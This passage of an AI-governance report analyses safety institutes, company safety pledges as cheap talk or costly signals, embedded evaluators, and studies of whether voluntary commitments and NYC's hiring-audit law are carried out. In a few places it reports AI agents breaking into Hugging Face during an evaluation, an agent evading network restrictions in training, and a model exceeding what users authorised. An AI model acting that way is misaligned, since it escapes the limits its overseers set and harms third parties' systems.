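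It is much harder to establish what anyone did with these findings. In its April report, the institute advises organisations that might be attacked to take steps such as installing security updates and controlling access, but makes no recommendations to Anthropic. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release, saying it was too powerful. That fits the institute's findings, but Anthropic had its own tests and announced the model before the institute published. Private results from the early access may have influenced the company, but the published evaluation doesn't show whether they did.

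The system cards for later models, in which developers describe each model's tests and risks, provide better evidence. Transformer reports that Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 each list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none from the US center. So the developers received the UK findings and took them seriously enough to publish them, though they may not have fixed the vulnerabilities.

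The US government took the strongest action. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, access to the models was interrupted, and senior officials then pressed the department to help restore it. The US center, whose experts assess such models for the government, had apparently tested the model only days before it went offline, and its head had been briefed on the model's abilities. In Transformer's account, the decision came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and the center's evaluations had little influence on it.

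### Whether institutes lower risk

Measuring different companies' models is probably the institutes' clearest contribution. A developer can test its own models but usually can't test a rival's unreleased ones, and outsiders may suspect that its warnings are marketing. The UK institute has tracked cyber capabilities since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with earlier models from several companies. It also uses this tracking to estimate how fast those capabilities grow. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* (2026) reports that the institute shortened its estimate of the doubling time from eight months to 4.7.

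Institutes also give governments in-house experts. The UK institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre. Without such experts, a government would have to rely on the developers to explain the danger. The UK's 2026 Budget allocated £40 million to a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). It is unclear whether the institute influenced that decision. The unit could supply part of the missing fourth step, but a count of safety institutes would probably not include it.

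Safety institutes may also lead developers to fix faults before release. CAISI says its agreements drive "voluntary product improvements". This is plausible, since a developer that learns of a serious fault early can often fix it easily and would look reckless if it ignored a government warning. Relying on consent may even help, because a company may be more willing to share a model without safeguards with a body that can't punish it.

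The main objection is that the institutes can find a danger without being able to stop it. A test changes nothing if the developer wants to release the model anyway or ministers don't want to hear bad news. A developer that expects a damaging report can also refuse access. Testing before release can come too late, because harm can occur during the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Tests can also make things worse if they miss a danger and the developer takes the result as evidence that the model is safe.

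AI safety institutes do lack power, but advice alone can still change behaviour. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents, can't order anyone to do anything, yet regulators and companies have carried out most of its recommendations. An aviation regulator can turn the Board's advice into binding rules, an advantage that AI institutes mostly lack. The Board also publishes whether each recommendation led to acceptable action. No comparable public record exists for AI institutes, so the debate about their influence rests largely on anecdotes.

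### A record of fixes that could settle it

A useful record would list every serious fault an institute reported, with the date, the severity, and whether the developer already knew about it. It would also show what the developer changed, whether the change came before release, and whether the fix worked when the institute tested again. It would have to include faults the developer chose not to fix, because a list of successes alone would make any institute look effective.

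The value of an institute's testing depends heavily on whether the developer already knew about the faults it finds. Suppose the developer's own testers find 40 faults, the institute finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The developer found two thirds of the faults the institute found, so if it found two thirds of all faults, there are about 60 in total. The institute's testing would then reduce the number of unfound faults from 20 to 10. If 28 of the institute's 30 faults had been on the developer's list, the estimated total would be about 43, and the institute would have added just 2. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. It assumes the two searches are independent, but testers on both sides tend to find the easy faults first, so the true number of faults is probably higher.

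Dangerous capabilities need a different kind of record, because there may be no single fault to fix. With Mythos Preview, the question was who should get access and under what safeguards. A developer could write down its release plan before the institute reports, and an auditor could then compare the plan with what the developer did. France's institute suggests something similar for evaluators with limited resources: before testing, they should identify the decision a test will inform and the results that would change it.

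If developers fixed most of the severe faults before release, including many they had missed themselves, the institutes would be lowering risk even without legal powers. If developers mostly fixed minor faults and released models with severe ones still open, the objection would be largely correct. Institutes could publish the totals without describing any fault, which would respect the secrecy that Canada's institute recommends. The US center could start with its 40 evaluations, if the administration let it publish again.

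## When a commitment is cheap and when it is costly

Much of AI governance, including safety institutes' access to unreleased models and most frontier safety frameworks, depends on companies' promises. Outsiders can't directly see how careful a company is, so they would like to infer it from its promises. Whether they can depends on what the company gives up by making a promise and what it would lose by breaking it, a question economists and political scientists have studied since the 1970s.

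### What a free statement can convey

*Cheap talk* is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making or breaking. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that it can carry some information, as long as the speaker and the listener want roughly similar things.

Here is their standard example, adapted to AI. Suppose a developer knows how dangerous its new model is on a scale from 0 to 100, while a regulator knows only that every value is equally likely. The regulator wants the strictness of the rules to match the danger, so a danger of 40 calls for a strictness of 40. The developer always wants rules 10 points looser than the regulator does, and both sides know it. The developer can't credibly report an exact number, because if the regulator believed it, the developer would understate the danger.

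A rough report can still be honest. Suppose danger runs from 0 to 100, and the developer wants rules 10 points looser than the danger warrants. It says "high" when the danger is above 70 and "low" when it is below, and the regulator sets strictness at the average of the reported range, 85 or 35. A developer whose model is at 80 wants a strictness of 70, which is closer to 85, so it truthfully says "high". At 60 it wants 50, which is closer to 35, so it truthfully says "low". But if the developer wants rules 25 or more points looser, no dividing line keeps its reports honest, and the regulator should ignore them. Even when the developer wants only slightly looser rules, the regulator may ignore its reports, and then the developer has no reason to make them accurate.

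A company's statements about danger are useful when its interests are close to the public's, and they become less useful as competition makes those interests diverge.

### When a pledge separates careful developers from careless ones

A *costly signal* is an act that an insincere party would find not worth imitating. The economist Michael Spence introduced the idea in 1973 with the example of job applicants. Employers can't see applicants' ability, but a degree takes less effort for able students. If the extra pay is worth the effort for able students but not for others, only able students get degrees. Employers can then treat a degree as a sign of ability, even if the course taught nothing useful.

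The same condition applies to a safety pledge:

cost to a careful developer < benefit of pledging < cost to a careless developer

Suppose pledging brings a developer goodwill worth 5. Keeping the pledge costs a careful developer 3, because it already does much of the work, and costs a careless one 8, because it would have to hire a safety team and delay products. The careful developer gains 2 by pledging and the careless one would lose 3, so only the careful developer pledges. Outsiders can then tell which kind of company a developer is by whether it pledges.

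This no longer holds if developers can drop the pledge without penalty. The careless developer can pledge, collect the 5 and drop the pledge when the time comes to keep it. The careful developer can save 3 by doing the same. In practice, dropping a pledge usually brings some penalty, such as bad press or the loss of staff who believed in it, and the size of that penalty matters a great deal.

| Penalty for dropping the pledge | Careful developer | Careless developer | What outsiders learn |
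|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pledges, then drops it, gaining 5 | Pledges, then drops it, gaining 5 | Nothing |
| 4 | Pledges and keeps it, gaining 2 | Pledges, then drops it, gaining 1 | Nothing from the pledge, a lot from whether the developer keeps it |
| 6 | Pledges and keeps it, gaining 2 | Does not pledge | The developer is careful |

In the middle row, a tally of pledges is useless but a record of kept pledges would be very informative.

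The benefit can also grow too large. If a scandal raises the goodwill from 5 to 9, the careless developer will make even a pledge it can't escape, because it still gains 1. More companies then sign, and outsiders learn less from each signature.

The condition is harder to meet in real life than in the example. The pledge has to cost careless companies more *because* they are careless. If the cost depends mostly on size, a rich careless company may find the pledge easier to make than a small careful one does. And even a pledge that every careful company makes and every careless one refuses may not make anyone much safer, just as a company can comply with a law without changing anything.

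### Ways of paying for a promise

In 1997, the political scientist James Fearon distinguished between two ways that states convince rivals they will fight, *tying hands* and *sunk costs*. A leader who makes a public threat ties their hands, because the threat is free but backing down is humiliating. A leader who mobilises troops incurs a sunk cost, because the money is gone whether or not there is a war.

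*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) added *instalment costs*, which the sender continues to incur over time, and *reducible costs*, which the sender incurs at the start but can recover through later conduct. *Decoding Intentions*, a brief from CSET, the Georgetown think tank that keeps the AGORA archive, applied all four mechanisms to AI. The table pairs the brief's examples with recent cases, some of which match only loosely.

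| Kind of cost | When the developer pays | CSET's example | Recent case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test models | Anthropic's pledge to pause |
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever happens next | Large investments in testing facilities | OpenAI's training pauses and shelved release |
| Instalment cost | Repeatedly, in the future | Continuing verification of AI systems | Evaluators working inside companies |
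| Reducible cost | At once, but partly recoverable | Investment in more interpretable models | Signing the EU code of practice |
| Almost none | Hardly ever | | The White House accord |

In Quek's experiments, every kind of cost could make a signal more credible when the cost was high, but only reducible costs worked when it was low. The experiments concerned international relations, so they are only weak evidence about AI companies, but they do suggest that outsiders should give little weight to a small reputational risk.

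### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework. The policy tied levels of dangerous capability to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic promised to pause training or release if a model reached a capability level before the matching safeguards were ready. Making the promise required no immediate sacrifice, but keeping it could later mean delaying a model.

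Some of that cost came in May 2025, when Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards (ASL-3), mainly against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) says that it did this alone and "at reasonable costs". The higher levels looked far more expensive. Anthropic cites a RAND report that found it is "currently not possible" to secure model weights, the files that contain a trained model, against the most capable state hackers. Anthropic removed its pledge to pause on 24 February 2026, before reaching those levels.

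Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, which may make the world less safe. In explaining why it changed its policy, the company also blamed the political climate and the difficulty of telling whether a model had crossed a threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, adds that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from declaring that it had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

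Anthropic lost some trust by breaking the pledge, but no regulator could fine it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now think safety commitments from any AI lab are worthless.

In the numerical example, even the careful developer drops its pledge when the penalty for doing so is below 3, so Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge doesn't show that it was careless all along. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards, and it promised a public Risk Report every three to six months and a list of safety goals that it will grade itself against. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more positively, partly because they think an honest policy is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep.

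The pledge was also weaker from the start than many people thought. Its first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless rival. The second version, from October 2024, widened this to cover any rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic also judged for itself whether a model had reached a threshold, so it could have avoided the restrictions by deciding that one hadn't. Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards in doubtful cases, but outsiders had no way to enforce that.

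Anthropic lost a potentially powerful signal when it gave up the pledge. Williams and Freund point out that a pause would have been credible evidence that the company thought the risks were serious, and could have pushed others to act. A Risk Report that calls the risk unacceptable while the company releases the model anyway won't have the same effect. The reports could still be useful as cheap talk. Anthropic has promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks, and because doing so is bad for business, an admission of high risk is more credible than a reassurance.

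### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved release

A company usually gives up more by acting than by promising, and in 2026 OpenAI took several actions that delayed its own work. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models it was preparing to release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. After an agent evaded network restrictions during training on 20 September, OpenAI stopped that run. It then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported that month.

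A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to its flagship model. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what users had authorised it to do.

These are sunk costs, since OpenAI can't get back the weeks of training it lost or the sales it would have made in October. It has not published an estimate of either. The losses are better evidence of caution than a statement would be, but a careless company might have accepted them too. By the end of September, the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating AI companies, and OpenAI faced a Senate inquiry over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to act, since few businesses want to buy an agent that might exceed its authority and break into someone else's computers.

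Suppose, in the earlier example, that shelving the release costs OpenAI 8 in lost revenue, but releasing the model would have cost it 6 in lawsuits and angry customers. The net cost of shelving it is then only 2, which is less than the benefit of 5, so a careless company would shelve it too.

The September pause is harder to explain this way, because it went well beyond the run in which the incident happened. A company that wanted only to look responsible could have stopped the faulty run and announced a review. But the Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer, which gave OpenAI a strong reason to do more than the minimum. OpenAI also decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough for it to resume.

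Anthropic also said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August, that it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. It does not appear ever to have paused under its pledge, but it did so six months after dropping it. A tally of commitments would have counted the dropped pledge as a loss in February and would not have counted the pauses in August.

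### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting independent evaluators work inside it. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same, with "employee-like access". A company that does this has to keep giving up staff time and risking leaked secrets and unflattering reports. This commitment also comes closer than most to meeting the separating condition, because an honest evaluator does more damage to a careless company, which has more to hide.

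This depends on the terms, because restrictions on evaluators help careless companies most. If a company can redact bad findings or choose whom evaluators talk to, the careless company's cost might fall from 8 to 4 while the careful company's stays near 3. Both would then invite evaluators in. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets. That fear is reasonable, since information can be both commercially valuable and relevant to safety.

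Anthropic later became more flexible, but its agreement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, still carries much of the cost. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun work and would publish its results. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings, and METR can publicly question the redactions.

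Anthropic's other evaluators are less independent. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs approval before it can publish. Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that calls for embedded evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the company they assess. Accenture doesn't seem to meet that condition.

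OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November with four evaluators, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms are narrower than Altman's promise suggested:

- **Time:** Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives its own pilot six weeks.
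- **Scope:** METR can set its own priorities when it looks for misaligned behaviour, but only within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes OpenAI's admission that this is less than METR had proposed.
- **Staff:** Apollo must involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with any employee whom the company hasn't approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages.
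- **Publication:** Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Some terms also protect the evaluators. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. If it refuses to confirm something employees said, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers can then treat the refusal as evidence, which gives OpenAI less to gain from hiding a problem.

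Whether OpenAI has kept its word depends on which promise is meant. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge. He also points out that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. One danger of weak commitments is that a company can keep a vague promise and claim success without keeping a more demanding one it also made.

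Outside pressure is another plausible motive. California sued OpenAI the same week as the announcement, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents as evidence of a loss of control. Talks over evaluators were under way by mid-October, so the lawsuit can't have started the programme, but the threat of one may have encouraged it.

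### Signing the EU code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, offers developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond what the act required. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright.

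Signing the code commits a developer to less than it may seem to, because the AI Act binds developers whether they sign or not. Signatories take on some initial work, mostly documenting their tests and safeguards, and expect easier dealings with regulators in return. A company that already has a safety framework has done much of this work. Williams and Freund note that the information in Anthropic's Risk Reports is broadly what the code expects. A signature is therefore weak evidence that a developer is careful.

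A refusal is hard to interpret too. Refusing had drawbacks for Meta, which gave up a simpler way to show compliance and risked closer attention from the European Commission. It may have judged the code too demanding for its safety practices, but it may equally have wanted to oppose European regulation in public or found a less burdensome way to comply. For someone who cares mainly about catastrophic risk, xAI's partial signature is worth about as much as a full one, though someone counting signatories might leave it out.

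There has been little time to see whether the code works. In its first year, before the Commission could fine developers, a signatory that ignored the code risked little more than embarrassment.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. They also agreed to hire an independent auditor or evaluator and to put a board committee in charge of the whole system.

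The audits and tests would be valuable if companies did them well, but the accord makes it easy to do them badly. Trump called it "morally binding", and nobody can enforce it in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not commit to a common auditor or testing method. So a company can choose a lenient auditor and an easy test and still say it kept its word.

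The benefit of signing was also unusually large. After a summer in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems, a signature offered good publicity and perhaps a way to head off stricter rules. Because signing had almost no downside, we should expect both careful and careless companies to sign. Outsiders can learn little from whether a company signed. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting without signing, yet the AI Evaluator Forum's letter cites one of his posts among the industry's calls for embedded evaluators.

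*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and judges voluntary commitments by frontier companies to have the weakest institutional design. Rost cautions that the ratings are one analyst's judgement, but the accord fits the description well.

Still, the companies share some interests with each other and with the public. A disaster at one company would bring lawsuits and regulation for all of them. Each may also be willing to pay for outside audits if its rivals do, but reluctant to go first. A promise to hire an auditor can then be credible even if nothing enforces it, because a company that wants its rivals to follow gains nothing by misleading them. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and those meetings could make vague promises specific enough for outsiders to check.

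The conduct of Anthropic and OpenAI is weak evidence of whether the accord is changing what companies do, because both had promised embedded evaluators 17 days before it. Meta and Nvidia are a better test, because the Forum's letter cites posts supporting embedded evaluators by the heads of several AI companies, but none by Mark Zuckerberg or Jensen Huang. If either company lets an outside evaluator publish findings that embarrass it, the accord will probably deserve some of the credit.

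## Whether promises and rules are carried out

It is too early to tell whether the signatories of the September 2026 accord have kept it. But all of them except xAI made earlier promises to the White House under President Biden, and those are old enough to check.

### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more, including Nvidia, signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on how fully they had kept these commitments.

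The White House never defined what would count as keeping a commitment, so the researchers split the wording into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company limits access to its model weights to staff whose jobs require it. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, giving 480 scores each. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024 and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Two people scoring at random would have agreed about half the time, so the indicators left a lot of room for judgement.

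The preprint reports an average score of 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, lowest at 13%. Wang and colleagues' abstract in the conference proceedings gives an average of 52%. The preprint's averages for each commitment are below.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on capabilities, limits and risks | 64% |
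| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Test models by attacking them (red-teaming) | 35% |
| Use AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders for reporting flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 23% |

The score for protecting model weights is 17% in both abstracts but 23% in the preprint's results table. The whole difference comes from the software company Palantir, which has zero in the abstracts' figure and full marks in the table. On either figure, at least ten of the 16 companies had published nothing that earned them a point for protecting weights. This protection matters because a thief can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

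The 92% for labelling is too high, because eight of the companies make no audio or image models and got full marks with nothing to label. Without those 32 points, the overall average would be 50%.

Some other points were easy to earn. All 16 companies got one for joining an information-sharing forum, because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US safety institute. The researchers could show that a company's forum shares information about risks in only seven cases, and only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government. All 16 also reported their models' capabilities, which a company would do anyway to attract customers.

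Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices were already closer to the commitments. This would be a *selection effect*, in which the companies that sign are those that would have behaved that way anyway. The study didn't measure what each company was doing before it signed, so it can't show how much the commitments changed its behavior.

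### What a disclosure score misses

A score based on disclosure can be too low. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, so a company could fulfil the other seven without publishing anything and still score badly. Some secrecy about how model weights are protected is sensible, because describing the defences in detail could help a thief. A zero therefore means that the researchers found no evidence, and the company may have excellent security or none.

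The score can also be too high. The researchers checked whether a company had published evidence of a step, but couldn't check how well the step worked. They also gave credit for helpful steps even when the company's other actions had the opposite effect. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two organisations that fight child sexual exploitation, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual abuse material there.

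These errors don't necessarily cancel out. Suppose ten of the 16 companies protect their weights well but only three of those ten publish evidence, and two of the six careless companies publish reassuring documents. A disclosure score would credit five companies, or 31%, when the true figure is 63%, and it would be wrong about nine of the 16. If instead only two companies protected their weights well, and both published documents, as did four careless ones, the score would be 38% and the true figure 13%.

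Wang and colleagues suggest that companies should regularly report what they have done about each commitment, in a form that outsiders can verify. They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists its commitments beside its actions, but add that the page doesn't prove those actions were enough. Companies and researchers already disagree about what is enough. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by releasing material about its models' capabilities and limits, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing that went beyond public disclosure.

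### The Seoul commitments

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025. This promise is much easier to check because it had a deadline and required public documents.

According to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), 13 of the 16 signatories still had to write a framework, so the other three already had one and had little left to do. Four more companies joined after the summit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a report from the risk-management nonprofit SaferAI, lists which companies had published a framework by late 2025.

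| Status in late 2025 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Had not published one | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |
| Signed at Seoul but on neither SaferAI list | IBM, Samsung |

Twelve of the 20 signatories had kept the promise to publish a framework. Of the 13 that had no framework when they signed in Seoul, seven (54%) had kept it. The second figure better measures whether companies did something new, though some of the seven might have written a framework without the promise. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed, hadn't published frameworks, but two companies are too few for a useful comparison.

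The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) noted in a November update that companies had announced over half of the 12 frameworks in 2025, so most appeared in the last few weeks before the Paris summit or after it. xAI published its final version in August 2025, six months past the deadline.

xAI's framework also shows how a company can publish the document without doing much of what it promised. An earlier draft set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the final version left them out. In the month before the final version appeared, xAI had released a model, Grok 4, whose results on hacking tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual document for reporting test results, despite having promised to share such results.

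### How good the frameworks are

SaferAI scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Four equally weighted groups of criteria cover identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and deciding who in the company is responsible. Each score runs from 0% for no mention to 100% for exemplary treatment. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

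Under this approach, an ideal framework starts with a risk tolerance, which is the most risk the company will accept. The company then sets thresholds for two kinds of indicator. A *key risk indicator* measures danger, such as how well a model does on hacking tests, and a *key control indicator* measures safeguards, such as the share of harmful requests they block. If a risk indicator passes its threshold, the safeguards must reach theirs. If they can't, the company pauses development or release. Without a stated tolerance, outsiders can't judge whether the thresholds are strict enough.

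The frameworks scored between 8% and 34%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and none committed to a process for finding kinds of risk that nobody has thought of yet. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Most could improve a great deal by copying one another, since a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

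Eight companies appear in both studies.

| Company | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Frontier safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The two studies put the companies in nearly the same order, which is some reason to trust the ranking. Their scores are very different because they used different tests. Wang and colleagues gave a full point for adequate evidence that a company had taken a step, while SaferAI compared frameworks with the standards of industries with decades of practice. Neither percentage measures how safe a company is, so a rise from 18% to 36% does not show that risk has halved.

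Stelling and colleagues also warn that they scored only what the frameworks say. A company could have good practices that it doesn't describe, or break every promise it makes. It could get credit for a threshold set so high that no dangerous model would ever reach it. SaferAI also helped G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, write its framework, which came third with 24%. Anthropic's 34% is for the version of its policy that still included the pledge to pause.

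Broader ratings can rank the companies differently. The AI Safety Index, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, uses 33 indicators in six areas and covers much more than frameworks. It rates Google DeepMind above Meta, as does the rating site AI Lab Watch, which scores them 20% and 5%. SaferAI puts Meta narrowly ahead because Meta's framework is more explicit about how its models could cause harm and how it will monitor them after release, while Google DeepMind's leaves more to the company's discretion. The broader ratings are probably a better guide to how a company behaves, while SaferAI's are more useful for working out what it could later be held to.

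### New York City's hiring law

Binding rules should be carried out more reliably than promises, because breaking them can cost money. But most AI laws are too new to have much of a record. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, is one of the few exceptions.

Local Law 144 covers employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. An employer must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The auditor calculates an *impact ratio*, which is the rate at which the tool selects one group divided by the rate for the most-selected group. If a tool passes 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate, but Local Law 144 sets no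 minimum.

*Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, describes an early check on the law. In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit report.

That 5% isn't a compliance rate, because the law may not cover all 267 employers. It applies only if the employer relies entirely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those reached by people. Employers judge for themselves whether they meet this test. If the law covered only the 14 employers that make up the 5%, the compliance rate was 100%. If it covered 140, including those 14, the rate was 10%. Wright and colleagues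 call this situation "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't treat a missing report as a breach because they don't know whether the law applies. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said it didn't apply to them.

The published reports probably also make the tools look better than they are. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in them were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, possibly most, fall below that line. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers may have good reason to do so, because a bad audit result could help rejected applicants win a discrimination case that costs much more than the city's fines, which are up to $1,500 a day for a violation, or about $550,000 a year.

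The law did change some behaviour. One employer told the researchers it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere. The law also created business for auditors and made some information public for the first time. But Wright and colleagues concluded that researchers couldn't tell whether the law was reducing or increasing discrimination in hiring.

The city did little to find out who was breaking the law. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the city council that her department, which enforces the law, was not an expert on AI and had received no new resources to make up for that when the law passed. She also said it had not received a significant number of complaints.

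The state comptroller's audit of the department's first two years of enforcement suggests why there were so few complaints. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls about these tools to the city's hotline never reached the department. Complaints were also an unreliable way to find violations, because an applicant rarely knows how much weight an employer gave to a tool.

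The department had also reviewed 32 bias audits that companies had posted, and it found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. Anyone who relied on the department's count would have thought that almost every employer was complying.

The comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", and the department agreed to most of his recommendations, including sending complaints to the right place and, where appropriate, interviewing employers and watching their tools in use. The law has not changed, so a tally would count it the same way in the years when the city barely enforced it and in any later years when it does.

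### Governments and their own rules

Governments can fail to carry out even rules that apply only to themselves. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho studied how US federal agencies implemented two executive orders and the AI in Government Act of 2020, all binding on the agencies. In a white paper on the subject, Lawrence and colleagues report that agencies often failed to implement the requirements, and they attribute this to weak leadership and a lack of capacity. They add that "checking these boxes is not the end itself", so even full implementation wouldn't have shown that agencies were using AI well.

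A president can dismiss the head of an agency that ignores an order, but not the head of a private company. If agencies still leave orders undone, there is even less reason to be confident, when an order asking for voluntary cooperation is signed, that developers will cooperate. However, a frontier developer has far more AI expertise than most agencies, so it is less likely to fail because it doesn't know how to comply.

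Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (January 2025) examined whether federal agencies had met two requirements that came with Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Agencies had to appoint a chief AI officer and publish a plan for complying with the government's rules on their use of AI. Trump revoked the order the month the assessment came out.

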